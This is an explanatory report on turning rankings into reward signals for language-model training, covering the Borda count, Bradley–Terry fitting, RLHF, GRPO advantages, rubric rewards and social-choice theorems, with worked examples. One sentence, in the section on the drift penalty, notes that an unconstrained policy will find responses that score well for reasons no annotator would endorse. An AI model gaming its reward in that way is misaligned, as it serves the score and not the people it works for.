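# Borda counts, Bradley–Terry models and weighted sums as ways to turn rankings into rewards

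## From judgements to a reward number

The Borda count, the Bradley–Terry model and linear scalarisation all turn many judgements about a set of options into one number per option. The Borda count, from voting theory, scores an option by its places in the voters' rankings. The Bradley–Terry model, from statistics, infers a hidden score for each option from the results of head-to-head comparisons. Linear scalarisation multiplies an option's score on each criterion by a fixed weight and adds the results, as when a teacher counts the exam for 70 per cent of the mark and the homework for 30.

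Borda counts, Bradley–Terry models and weighted sums are all used in training language models, the systems behind chatbots. The usual training method requires one number, the reward, for every answer the model writes. But the evidence about which answers are good mostly consists of many separate judgements, made by different people or under different criteria, which often contradict one another. Someone has to choose a rule for turning these judgements into a reward, and the choice affects how the trained model behaves.

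### Why training needs a number

In reinforcement learning, a system tries things out, receives a score called the *reward* for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever scored well. The *policy* is the rule the system acts by. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines it as a function from each state of the environment to a probability distribution over actions. For a language model, the state is the prompt, the action is the whole response, and the policy is the model itself, which gives every possible response some probability. In the standard set-up, a language model gets one reward for the whole response, whereas a robot might get one at every step.

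Reinforcement learning aims to make the average reward as high as possible, and a ranking is not enough to compute an average. Suppose one policy writes an excellent answer half the time and a useless one otherwise, while a second policy always writes a decent answer. Which policy is better depends on whether a decent answer is closer in value to an excellent one or a useless one, and the ranking doesn't include that. Reinforcement learning therefore needs *cardinal* information, which includes how much better one option is than another, but most of the human evidence is *ordinal*, meaning it includes only which option is better.

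### Why the evidence is mostly comparisons

*Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018) gives the usual objections to asking people for numbers directly: people do not naturally think "I like this film 0.4 much", and the number they give may change with their mood or even the weather. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) adds that raters who give absolute scores must apply the same standard to every item, whereas a comparison only requires them to look at the two items in front of them.

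*To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021) compared rating scales with pairwise comparisons in an experiment on computer-generated gestures. It measured how far the raters agreed with one another, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.62 with rating scales and 0.77 with pairwise comparisons, though the participants had no clear favourite between the methods. Gestures are very different from written answers, so the size of the gap probably does not carry over, but its direction fits the argument about steady standards.

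Ratings can be cheaper and easier to give than comparisons, as *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out, and comparisons are mainly useful once the leading contenders are known and need to be ranked. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) notes that ratings remain the default form of feedback in most applications, and identifies a setting in which a fixed budget produces more accurate scores when it is split between ratings and comparisons.

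Lambert reports that language-model developers commonly train on relative orderings and keep ratings as supplementary data. Some early projects let annotators mark on an eight-point scale how strongly they preferred one response, but the developers discarded this cardinal information and trained only on which response was preferred. The preferred response need not be good. If both answers are wrong, the label records only which was less bad.

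### Voters, whether people or criteria

Here, a *voter* is any source of a ranking, such as a person who picks the better of two answers or a criterion like accuracy or brevity used to rank them. The *preference share* of *a* over *b*, written P(*a* over *b*), is the fraction of voters who rank *a* above *b*, with a tie counting as half a vote for each. If 70 of 100 annotators prefer the first answer, its share is 0.7 and the other's is 0.3. A share can also come from asking a single judge the same question many times, if the judge's answers vary.

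A share of 0.7 can therefore reflect either mistakes by some annotators or a real difference in what people want. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard training methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around one shared truth. On that view, the thirty dissenters made a mistake that will average out with more data. But the thirty may want something different from an answer. In that case, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the split, and whoever fits a single reward to it is settling a dispute, much as an election does.

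Conflicting criteria can be counted in the same way as conflicting annotators. If accuracy and completeness favour one answer and brevity favours the other, the first has a preference share of two thirds, which any voting rule that works on shares can use. But unequal weights are easier to justify for criteria than for people. People have a claim to equal treatment, so a developer who gives some annotators a tenth of a vote owes them a reason. Giving brevity a tenth of the weight of accuracy wrongs nobody and may well be right. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) go further in *Rubrics as Rewards*, holding that factual correctness must outweigh secondary matters such as clarity of style.

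Criteria are also few. *Autorubric* (2026) trains a model on prompts with an average of 7.44 criteria each, all written or selected by experts. Annotators are normally a sample from a larger population, so their vote shares estimate that population's preferences, but a list of seven criteria is not a sample of anything. If the author leaves out a criterion, no statistical correction can recover it, and if the author splits accuracy into three items, accuracy gets three votes.

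### The first pipeline: a reward model fitted to comparisons

The older of the two training procedures relevant here is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became well known through ChatGPT. Annotators first compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. Developers then train a *reward model* on these choices. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response. Finally, they train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage.

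The reward model has to produce numbers although nobody gave it any. It does so through a loss function, a penalty that training makes as small as possible. For each comparison the penalty is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *r* is the reward model's output and σ, the logistic function, turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the chosen response scores 2 points above the rejected one, the penalty is about 0.13. If it scores 2 points below, the penalty is about 2.13. Over many thousands of comparisons this pushes winners up and losers down until the gaps match the observed choices as well as they can. The formula is the Bradley–Terry model at work, and it depends on differences alone, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing.

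In the last stage the policy does not chase reward without limit. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, usually the policy as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and an unconstrained policy will find responses that score well for reasons no annotator would endorse.

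If the policy can take any form, this objective has an exact solution, which shows why the size of a reward gap matters as well as its sign. In the notation used here, as Halpern and colleagues set out, the best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by exp(*r*/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.5. The best policy then produces the higher-reward response about 1.6 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 148 times as often when β is 0.1. A small error in the reward can therefore do little harm or a lot, depending on how hard the policy optimises against that reward.

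### The second pipeline: a group of responses and a rubric

A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, and developers can use the result as the reward. Medical advice and essays have no such definite check. One substitute is a *rubric*, a list of criteria that a judge, often another language model, uses to check each response. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement and distinguish analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions on a scale, from atomic rubrics, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions. Lambert prints a ten-item rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. One criterion is that the response names exactly five. Another, which is much harder to check, is that the language stimulates curiosity.

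Gunjal and colleagues turned such lists into rewards. They had a strong language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical prompts and as many scientific ones, with access to a reference answer. A smaller model then wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and a judge model scored them against the criteria. The scores on the separate criteria are usually combined into one number by a weighted sum, but the judge can instead read the whole rubric and give a single overall mark. Training on the overall mark worked best. On HealthBench, a test made of clinical conversations, it beat training on a judge's marks without a rubric by up to 31 per cent in relative terms.

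The 16 responses form a *rollout group*: several responses that a model samples for one prompt, and that training scores against one another. The method that uses them is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced with groups of 64. Each response gets an *advantage*, its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

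Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Earlier methods typically trained a second large model to predict the expected reward. GRPO saves that memory by using the group's mean reward instead. It still penalizes drift from a reference model. The rewards can come from any source, and in *DeepSeekMath* they came from a reward model, so developers can combine parts of the two pipelines.

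Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale, so rewards of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give exactly the same advantages as rewards of 9, 7 and 5. It keeps the relative spacing, which can determine whether training makes a response more or less likely. If a group has three responses with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the middle response has an advantage of about +0.59 and becomes more likely. If the rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0, the order is the same, but the middle response has an advantage of about −0.59 and becomes less likely.

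If every response in a group gets the same reward, none stands above the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A group in which most responses tie still contributes less than a varied one, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) warns, even if all the tied responses are wrong. If one response out of 16 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each failure gets an advantage of about −0.26 and the success gets about +3.9. If half the group had succeeded, every response would have an advantage of +1 or −1. The lopsided group therefore has a smaller total effect on the model, but its one success has a very strong effect. Lambert describes this extra emphasis on lopsided groups as a bias of the method. A variant named Dr. GRPO removes it by dropping the division by the standard deviation, but the model may then learn less from hard questions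 that few attempts get right. Rubrics make ties common. Seven yes-or-no criteria of equal weight allow only eight different scores, so a group of 16 must contain ties.

### Five voters, three options

A small example will serve for comparing the methods. Five voters rank three responses to the same prompt. Three of them rank A first, B second and C third. The other two rank B first, C second and A third. The preference shares follow by counting, with each cell giving the share of the row's option over the column's:

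| | over A | over B | over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 0.4 | – | 1 |
| **C** | 0.4 | 0 | – |

Three of the five voters rank A first, so A beats each of the other responses by three votes to two. The other two voters put A last, below even C, which every voter ranks behind B. Majority voting therefore picks A, while the Borda count picks B, which nobody ranks last. It is not obvious which result a developer should want, and the answer may depend on who the voters are. If they are five people, the two who put A last have the same standing as the other three. If they are five criteria and one of those two is safety, a developer might reasonably refuse to count them equally. Whichever response comes first, a reward must also reflect how much better one response is than another, and the five rankings give only the order.

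## The Borda count

In 1781 the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda described an election in which voters rank all the candidates and each candidate earns points for its place in each ranking. With *n* candidates, a first place earns *n* − 1 points, a second place *n* − 2, and so on down to 0 for last place. A candidate's Borda score is its total over all voters. Some writers give *n* points for a first place and 1 for a last, which adds the same amount to every total and so doesn't change the final order.

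The points also count wins. An option in first place beats the *n* − 1 options below it, an option in second place beats *n* − 2, and the last option beats none. An option's points are therefore the number of head-to-head votes it wins, over all voters and all rivals. Dividing by the largest number it could have won gives a share between 0 and 1:

$$\text{share}(a) \;=\; \frac{\text{points}(a)}{V\,(n-1)} \;=\; \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ over } b),$$

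where *V* is the number of voters. This average preference share is the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers *a* to a randomly chosen rival.

When every voter ranks every option, the three versions give the same order. Halpern and colleagues use the third, drawing rivals from a *comparison set*, which specifies the options being compared and how often each appears. Language-model data usually require this version because no annotator ranks every possible response. Rivals that appear more often count for more in the average, so the resulting order may differ from the one given by points by position.

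### The five voters again

In the earlier example, three voters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| | From the three voters | From the two voters | Borda points | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 0 = 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| **B** | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 7 | 0.7 |
| **C** | 3 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 | 0.2 |

B wins, although A is the *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other option in a one-on-one majority vote. The Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda, held that such an option should win whenever there is one.

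Deleting C changes the winner from B to A, even though no voter ranks C first and all five rank it below B. With C in the set, the two voters who prefer B rank C between B and A, so each puts B two points ahead of A. Their 4 points outweigh the majority's 3. Without C, each voter gives one point to the option they prefer, so the Borda count is the same as a majority vote and A wins 3 to 2.

### Plurality, Copeland and Kemeny

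Plurality voting, used in most British and American elections, counts only first places. Copeland's rule counts how many majority contests an option wins, regardless of the margin.

| Rule | What it counts | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Copeland | Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Borda | Votes won across all contests | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Kemeny's rule chooses the collective ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the voters' rankings, where a disagreement is a pair that one voter puts in the opposite order. The order A, B, C has four disagreements, because two voters rank both B and C above A. Borda's order, B, A, C, has five, and every other order has more. So plurality, Copeland and Kemeny all put A first here, and only Borda puts B first.

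Plurality often elects a different candidate from the other two. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates: 3 rank them ABCD, 5 ACBD, 7 BDCA and 6 CBDA. Plurality elects A, with 8 first places, although the other 13 voters rank A last. C is the Condorcet winner and wins under Copeland and Kemeny. Borda elects B, by 44 points to C's 38. B loses to C by 10 votes to 11, but all 21 voters prefer B to D, and only 14 prefer C to D. Supporters of Borda and Condorcet disagree mainly about whether B's landslide over D should make up for its one-vote loss to C.

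The difference between Borda and Copeland matters in training too. Many developers replace a split vote among annotators with the majority's choice before they fit a reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this discards the margins and leads to Copeland's order.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that, with three or more options, no rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one meets four conditions together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* gives them in roughly these terms:

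- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule must produce a collective ranking for every combination of rankings the voters might have.
- *The Pareto axiom*: if every voter puts *a* above *b*, the rule must put *a* above *b*.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no voter whose strict preferences always decide the collective ranking, whatever the others want.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective order of *a* and *b* depends only on how voters order *a* and *b*.

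The Borda count meets the first condition because any set of complete rankings produces totals, which can always be ordered, with ties if necessary. It meets the Pareto axiom because when every voter ranks *a* above *b*, each gives *a* at least one more point than *b*. B leads C by five points, one from each voter. No voter is a dictator, since all ballots count equally.

Borda violates independence. Suppose the two voters who ranked the responses B, C, A now rank them B, A, C. None of the five voters has changed their order of A and B, but the totals become 8 for A and 7 for B, so the collective order of A and B has flipped. Arrow's framework has a fixed set of options, so this example moves C to last place instead of deleting it. The effect is the same, because an option that everyone ranks last doesn't affect the order of the others.

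Majority voting between pairs satisfies independence but fails the first condition. Suppose three voters rank the options as follows: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one, and no ranking fits all three results. Borda gives every option 3 points and declares a tie. Copeland and Kemeny also avoid the cycle, but *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lists both among the rules that violate independence, so anyone who rejects Borda for that reason alone must reject them too.

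### Ranks as evidence of strength

The usual argument for independence is that it prevents spoilers. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) illustrates the problem with an invented electorate based on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty per cent rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 35 per cent rank Kasich first, Trump second and Rubio third; and 25 per cent rank Rubio first, Kasich second and Trump third. Sixty per cent prefer Kasich to Trump, but Trump wins under plurality because Rubio takes a quarter of the first places. The Borda count elects Kasich, with 135 points per 100 voters to Trump's 115.

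Maskin argues that independence is stronger than necessary for this purpose and that it excludes evidence about how strongly voters feel. If a voter places C between B and A, the gap in utility between B and A is probably larger than if C were above or below both. Suppose a voter's utilities for three options are drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. On average, the best and worst options are then half a unit apart, and neighbouring options a quarter. Maskin's inference requires only that an observer has no advance reason to treat the options differently, so it also applies to other distributions. But the exact two-to-one ratio, which is also the ratio of the gaps in Borda points, would not hold for every distribution.

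Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition, *modified independence*. If each voter orders *a* and *b* the same way in two sets of ballots, and places the same number of options between them, then the collective order of *a* and *b* must be the same for both sets. Plurality still fails this condition, because Rubio never stands between Kasich and Trump and so should not affect their order, but under plurality he does. Borda satisfies it, because the number of options between *a* and *b* fixes the difference in points that each voter gives them.

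Maskin then proves that Borda is the only rule that satisfies modified independence, unrestricted domain and five milder conditions. The rule must treat voters alike (*anonymity*) and options alike (*neutrality*). An option that rises in some voters' rankings must not fall in the collective one, and if two options are tied, a rise that moves one above the other in a voter's ranking must break the tie. If several groups of voters each produce the same strict ranking, its top option must also come first when the groups vote together. The collective order must also not jump at the boundary where two options tie.

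The original proof needs a continuum of voters, but *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the result to finite numbers of voters by substituting another condition for the last one. The condition about groups also matters when there are only three options. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler, 2024) constructs three-option rules that meet modified independence and the standard fairness conditions but are far from Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler, 2024) shows that with four or more options, modified independence, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto axiom are enough to leave only the Borda count, for both finite and infinite electorates.

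How much this supports Borda depends on whether ranks are evidence of strength in a given set of options. If C is a lightly edited copy of B, a voter who ranks C between B and A reveals almost nothing about how far apart B and A are, and near-duplicates are common among generated responses. The theorem also has a consequence that is not stated in its conditions. As Maskin notes, one voter who places *a* two places above *b* exactly cancels two voters who place *b* one place above *a*. This can pass for equal treatment when the voters are people, but when they are criteria it means that one place on accuracy is worth one place on brevity, which needs its own justification. A developer can weight the criteria differently and lose only anonymity, but must then justify each weight.

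### Why the points are evenly spaced

An older argument for the Borda count is H. Peyton Young's 1974 proof that it is the only rule for choosing winners that satisfies four axioms. *Neutrality* requires that the rule treat all options alike. *Consistency* requires that if two separate groups of voters both choose an option, the combined group chooses it too. *Faithfulness* requires that a lone voter gets their favourite. *Cancellation* requires that if every pair of options splits the voters evenly, all the options tie.

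Young later showed that any consistent rule that treats voters alike and options alike must award points by position. Plurality is one such rule, with 1 point for first place and 0 for every other place. Cancellation then requires the points to be evenly spaced. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is split one to one, so all three must tie. A and C each get the points for one first place and one last place, while B gets the points for two second places. They tie only if a second place is worth exactly halfway between a first and a last. Plurality violates cancellation because it would put A and C ahead of B.

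Consistency is attractive for reward modelling because developers collect judgements in batches, and a response that comes first in each batch should not lose when they pool the data. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein obtain a similar result with monotonicity in place of faithfulness, and they do not require each voter's preferences to be transitive. That fits comparison data better, because an annotator who sees one pair at a time may well prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

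### Broad support and majority support

The Borda count favors options that many voters find acceptable. One measure of this is the number of times an option must swap places with the one directly above it before every voter ranks it first. B needs three swaps, one for each voter who ranks it second. A needs four, two for each of the two voters who rank it last, and C needs eight. Subtracting these numbers from 10, the highest possible score, gives Borda totals of 7 for B, 6 for A and 2 for C. *Consistency, unanimity, and the Borda rule in social ranking* (2026) describes this closeness to unanimity as one of the rule's fundamental properties.

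Another argument for Borda is that it uses more of the information voters provide. Marginal Revolution's *The Borda Count is the Best Method of Voting* (2025) objects that plurality ignores everything below first place, and that pairwise votes lose information about the distribution of whole rankings. The second objection also applies to Borda, because Borda scores can be computed from the pairwise shares. Unlike Copeland, however, Borda takes the pairwise margins into account.

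The Borda count also has the advantage of satisfying the Pareto axiom, but this is guaranteed only when rankings are complete. If annotators compare *a* only with strong responses and *b* only with weak ones, *b* can win a larger share of its comparisons even though everyone would prefer *a* to *b*.

The oldest objection to the Borda count is that it can override a majority. Three of the five voters rank A first, and A still loses. Much larger majorities can lose too. Suppose a share *p* of the voters rank A first and B second, while the rest rank B first and A last. With *n* options, B wins whenever *p* is below (*n* − 1)/*n*. That threshold is two thirds for three options and almost 94 per cent for sixteen, the size of some rollout groups. With sixteen options, a few opponents can outweigh A's supporters because each opponent ranks A fifteen places below B, while each supporter ranks A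 only one place above B.

Donald Saari, a mathematician and one of Borda's main defenders, replies that majority votes are also distorted, by ballots that ought to cancel out. Suppose six voters join the original five: two rank the options A, C, B, two rank them C, B, A and two rank them B, A, C. These six rank each option first, second and last equally often, so their ballots seem to give no reason to prefer any option. They add 6 points to every Borda total, which leaves the Borda order unchanged. But B now beats A by six votes to five and C by seven to four, so the Condorcet winner has changed from A to B. Saari takes this as a fault in majority voting. A supporter of Condorcet can answer that four of the six new voters do prefer B to A, and that counting them in a majority vote between A and B is not a fault. The two sides disagree about whether a perfectly balanced block of rankings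 contains information about a single pair, which cannot be settled by arithmetic.

Halpern and colleagues report another classic criticism, that Borda favours bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Suppose everyone ranks M second, while half the voters rank X first and the other half rank it last. M and X tie if there are three options, but with sixteen, M gets an average of 14 points per voter and X gets 7.5, although a direct vote between them is still an even split. The developer of a chatbot that gives everyone much the same answer may want this preference for M. It's also unclear whether M is bland, because a response that everyone ranks second out of sixteen may be nearly as good as each person's favourite or far worse, and rankings don't show which.

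Voters can also manipulate the Borda count by *burying* a rival, which means ranking it lower than they honestly would. If A's three supporters report A, C, B, the totals become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A wins. A would also win if only two of them did this. Burying is risky, though, because it leaves C, which all five voters consider worse than B, only one point behind A.

Every reasonable alternative has this problem too. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, if at least three options can win, every non-dictatorial rule that picks a single winner from rankings sometimes gives a voter a reason to rank dishonestly. Maskin adds that asking voters for numerical utilities would make matters worse, since they would then have a reason to exaggerate even between two options. The risk depends on the voters. Users who want a chatbot to share their politics have a motive to rank the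 opposing answer dishonestly low, while hired annotators usually have less of one. If the rankings come from criteria such as brevity, whoever writes the criteria may still have a motive to manipulate the result.

### Counting wins in noisy data

So far each ranking has been a vote, but comparisons can also be error-prone measurements of one underlying order. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, show that counting wins recovers that order about as well as any method can, without assuming a formula for the probability that one option beats another. They call the procedure Copeland counting, but it adds up individual wins and ignores which option won each majority contest, so this report classes it as a Borda count.

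In their model, each pair of options has a fixed but unknown probability that the first beats the second. An option's true score is its chance of beating a random member of the set. Every pair gets *r* opportunities for a comparison, each of which happens with probability *p*, and all outcomes are independent. The task is to find the *k* options with the highest true scores. The difficulty depends on the gap between the scores of the option in place *k* and the next one down. Counting wins finds the right set, with an error probability of at most 1/*n*¹⁴, if

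$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; 8\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n\,p\,r}}.$$

Conversely, if the 8 becomes 1/7, every possible method will in some cases err at least one time in seven, even if it is allowed to assume that the data follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Counting is near-optimal in the sense that the two bounds shrink at the same rate as data accumulate, but the bounds are far apart. With 100 options and about 10,000 comparisons for each, the guarantee requires a gap of 17 percentage points, while the impossibility result applies at a gap of 0.3 points. *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting* (2022) brings the bounds closer together for pairwise data and extends the analysis to rankings of small subsets.

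Shah and Wainwright also compared counting with Spectral MLE, an algorithm designed for Bradley–Terry data, on simulated comparisons of 500 items. When the data followed the Bradley–Terry model, both methods found the top 125 items without error, and counting took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing time. When the data mixed two groups of people with opposite preferences, counting still succeeded and Spectral MLE often failed. The second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the study defined the correct answer as the order of average win shares, which is what counting estimates. Someone who thinks the Condorcet winner should come first would reject that definition.

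Their tests on real data avoid this problem because the questions had checkable answers. Online workers judged which of two pairs of cities was further apart, which of two piano keys was higher and which of two texts had more spelling mistakes. Between 17 and 40 per cent of the individual judgements were wrong. Counting made fewer errors than Spectral MLE on all three tasks, though each task had only 8 to 16 items.

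In language-model training, the assumption most likely to fail is that every pair is equally likely to be compared. If some responses are compared more often, or mostly with weak ones, their raw number of wins partly reflects how the comparisons were assigned. The independence assumption can also fail, for instance when one annotator who consistently prefers long answers supplies many of the labels.

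## The Bradley–Terry model and latent utility

The Borda count takes each win at face value. The Bradley–Terry model treats a win as evidence about a *latent utility*, a number that each option has but nobody observes. The gap between two utilities determines how often one option beats the other:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) \;=\; \sigma(u_a - u_b) \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_a-u_b)}}.$$

Options with equal utilities each win half the time. The better option wins 73 per cent of comparisons when the utility gap is 1, and 95 per cent when it is 3. Some writers replace the utility *u* with a positive strength *s* = e^*u*, which turns the formula into *s_a*/(*s_a* + *s_b*). An option three times as strong as its rival wins three comparisons out of four.

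Developers have the wins and want the utilities. The usual method is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the utilities that make the observed results most probable. If *a* beat *b* on *w_ab* occasions, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of all the results together is

$$L(u) \;=\; \prod_{a \neq b} \sigma(u_a-u_b)^{\,w_{ab}}.$$

The loss for training a reward model is the negative logarithm of this product, which is a sum over all comparisons. A reward model is therefore a Bradley–Terry model in which a neural network computes each utility from the text.

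### Chess, sensations and choices

The model goes back to Ernst Zermelo's *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), on rating chess players in tournaments where some pairs had played more games than others. The German name for the strengths was *Spielstärken* (playing strengths), and *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) still calls them strengths. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes Zermelo's paper as far ahead of its time. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, possibly without knowing about Zermelo, and the Elo ratings of chess players are also based on it. The utilities are the logarithms of the strengths. Bradley and Terry advised readers to use these logarithms to judge differences between options, according to *Was the Rasch model Almost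 the Zermelo model?*.

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927. In his model, each option makes an impression on the judge equal to the option's true value plus a random error, and the judge picks the option with the stronger impression. Thurstone's model uses normally distributed errors. Replacing them with errors from a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that describes the largest of many random quantities, gives the Bradley–Terry model. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a psychological rationale for each. Thurstone's model follows if an impression is the average of many small stimuli, and Bradley–Terry follows if it is the strongest of them.

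In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived the same formula from his *choice axiom*, which requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on offer. If diners choose three dishes 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the time and the third runs out, the axiom predicts 62.5 and 37.5 per cent for the other two. Choices obey the axiom exactly when each option has a fixed strength and its probability of being chosen is its share of the total strength on offer. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. The axiom is implausible when options are nearly identical. If diners split evenly between fish and steak, and the kitchen adds a second, almost identical steak, the axiom predicts that fish will drop to a third of the orders, although nobody who wanted fish has a reason to switch.

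Luce's axiom also extends the model to full rankings. In the *Plackett–Luce model*, a voter picks a favourite from all the options, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on:

$$P(A, B, C) \;=\; \frac{s_A}{s_A+s_B+s_C} \times \frac{s_B}{s_B+s_C}.$$

Hunter (2004) proves in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that the extension is consistent, meaning that the probability of A ranking above B is the same whether or not the voter also ranks C.

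### What the comparisons determine

Only differences between utilities matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. In language-model training, it can be chosen separately for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, a reward of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of code written for another prompt therefore does not show that the poem is the better answer.

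The noise in people's choices sets the unit of utility. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, write the probability of choosing *a* over *b* as σ((*u_a* − *u_b*)/τ), where τ is the size of the random errors, and then set τ to 1. Some such convention is needed because doubling both the utilities and τ leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose two responses differ by 1 unit, and ordinary annotators prefer the better one 73 per cent of the time. Annotators who make errors half as large prefer it 88 per cent of the time, so the fitted reward gap doubles to 2 even though the responses are the same. If the developer doesn't change the drift penalty β, the reward then has twice as much weight relative to the penalty when the policy is trained.

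### When there is no finite fit

If an option never loses, raising its utility always makes the observed results more probable, so no finite value is best. The same happens to a group of options that wins every comparison with the rest. If two groups are never compared with each other, the data can't determine their relative utilities. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford stated the condition that excludes all these cases: however one divides the options into two groups, each group must have at least one win over the other. The best fit is then finite and unique up to an added constant.

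Hunter encountered this problem with the 2002 NASCAR season, in which 87 drivers took part in 36 races. Four of them finished last in every race they entered, so Hunter had to remove them before fitting a Plackett–Luce model. Even a finite estimate can be based on very little data. A driver who came fourth in the only race he entered got a utility of 4.15, while one who averaged twelfth place over all 36 races got 2.08.

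Reward modelling has far sparser data. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast it with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two language models. The Arena data they cite contain over 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in one comparison, so every response has either won all its comparisons or lost them all. Fitting a separate utility to each response would therefore give no finite estimates. A neural network can still learn from such data because it scores responses by features they share, such as tone or correctness, and responses with a given feature win some comparisons and lose others. But a network flexible enough to separate every winner from its loser can keep reducing the loss by widening the gaps between their scores, so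 the size of the gaps depends partly on when training stops. Glickman mentions the remedy of placing a prior distribution on the utilities, which keeps the estimates finite but also influences their scale.

### Fitting the five voters

Three of the five voters rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If each ranking counts as three pairwise comparisons, each response's wins equal its Borda points: 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. Ford's condition holds even though C lost all five comparisons with B, because C beat A twice and A beat B three times.

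Zermelo's method for finding the fit, which Hunter generalises, starts with any positive strengths and repeatedly applies the update

$$s_a \;\leftarrow\; \frac{W_a}{\sum_{b \neq a} N_{ab}/(s_a+s_b)},$$

where *W_a* is the number of wins for *a* and *N_ab* is the number of comparisons between *a* and *b*, here always 5. If every strength starts at 1, the sum below the line is 5/2 + 5/2 = 5 for each option. The new strengths are 6/5, 7/5 and 2/5, in proportion to the wins. In the next round, the sum for A is 5/(1.2 + 1.4) + 5/(1.2 + 0.4), or about 5.05, so A's strength becomes 6/5.05 = 1.19. B's becomes 1.49 and C's 0.34. Further rounds change the strengths less and less, until B has 1.36 times A's strength and C has 0.29 times. Taking logarithms, with A fixed at 0, gives utilities of about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

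At this point each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. B, for example, should win 2.9 of its five comparisons with A and 4.1 of its five with C, which makes 7. The order B, A, C is also the Borda order. The individual pairs fit much less well:

| | Actual share | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |
| C over A | 40% | 22% |

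All three predictions are too low by the same 18 points because the model's win totals must match those in the votes. If the model underpredicts A's wins against B, it must overpredict A's wins against C by the same amount, and the same applies to B and C. The model therefore preserves the totals but loses the circular pattern in the votes.

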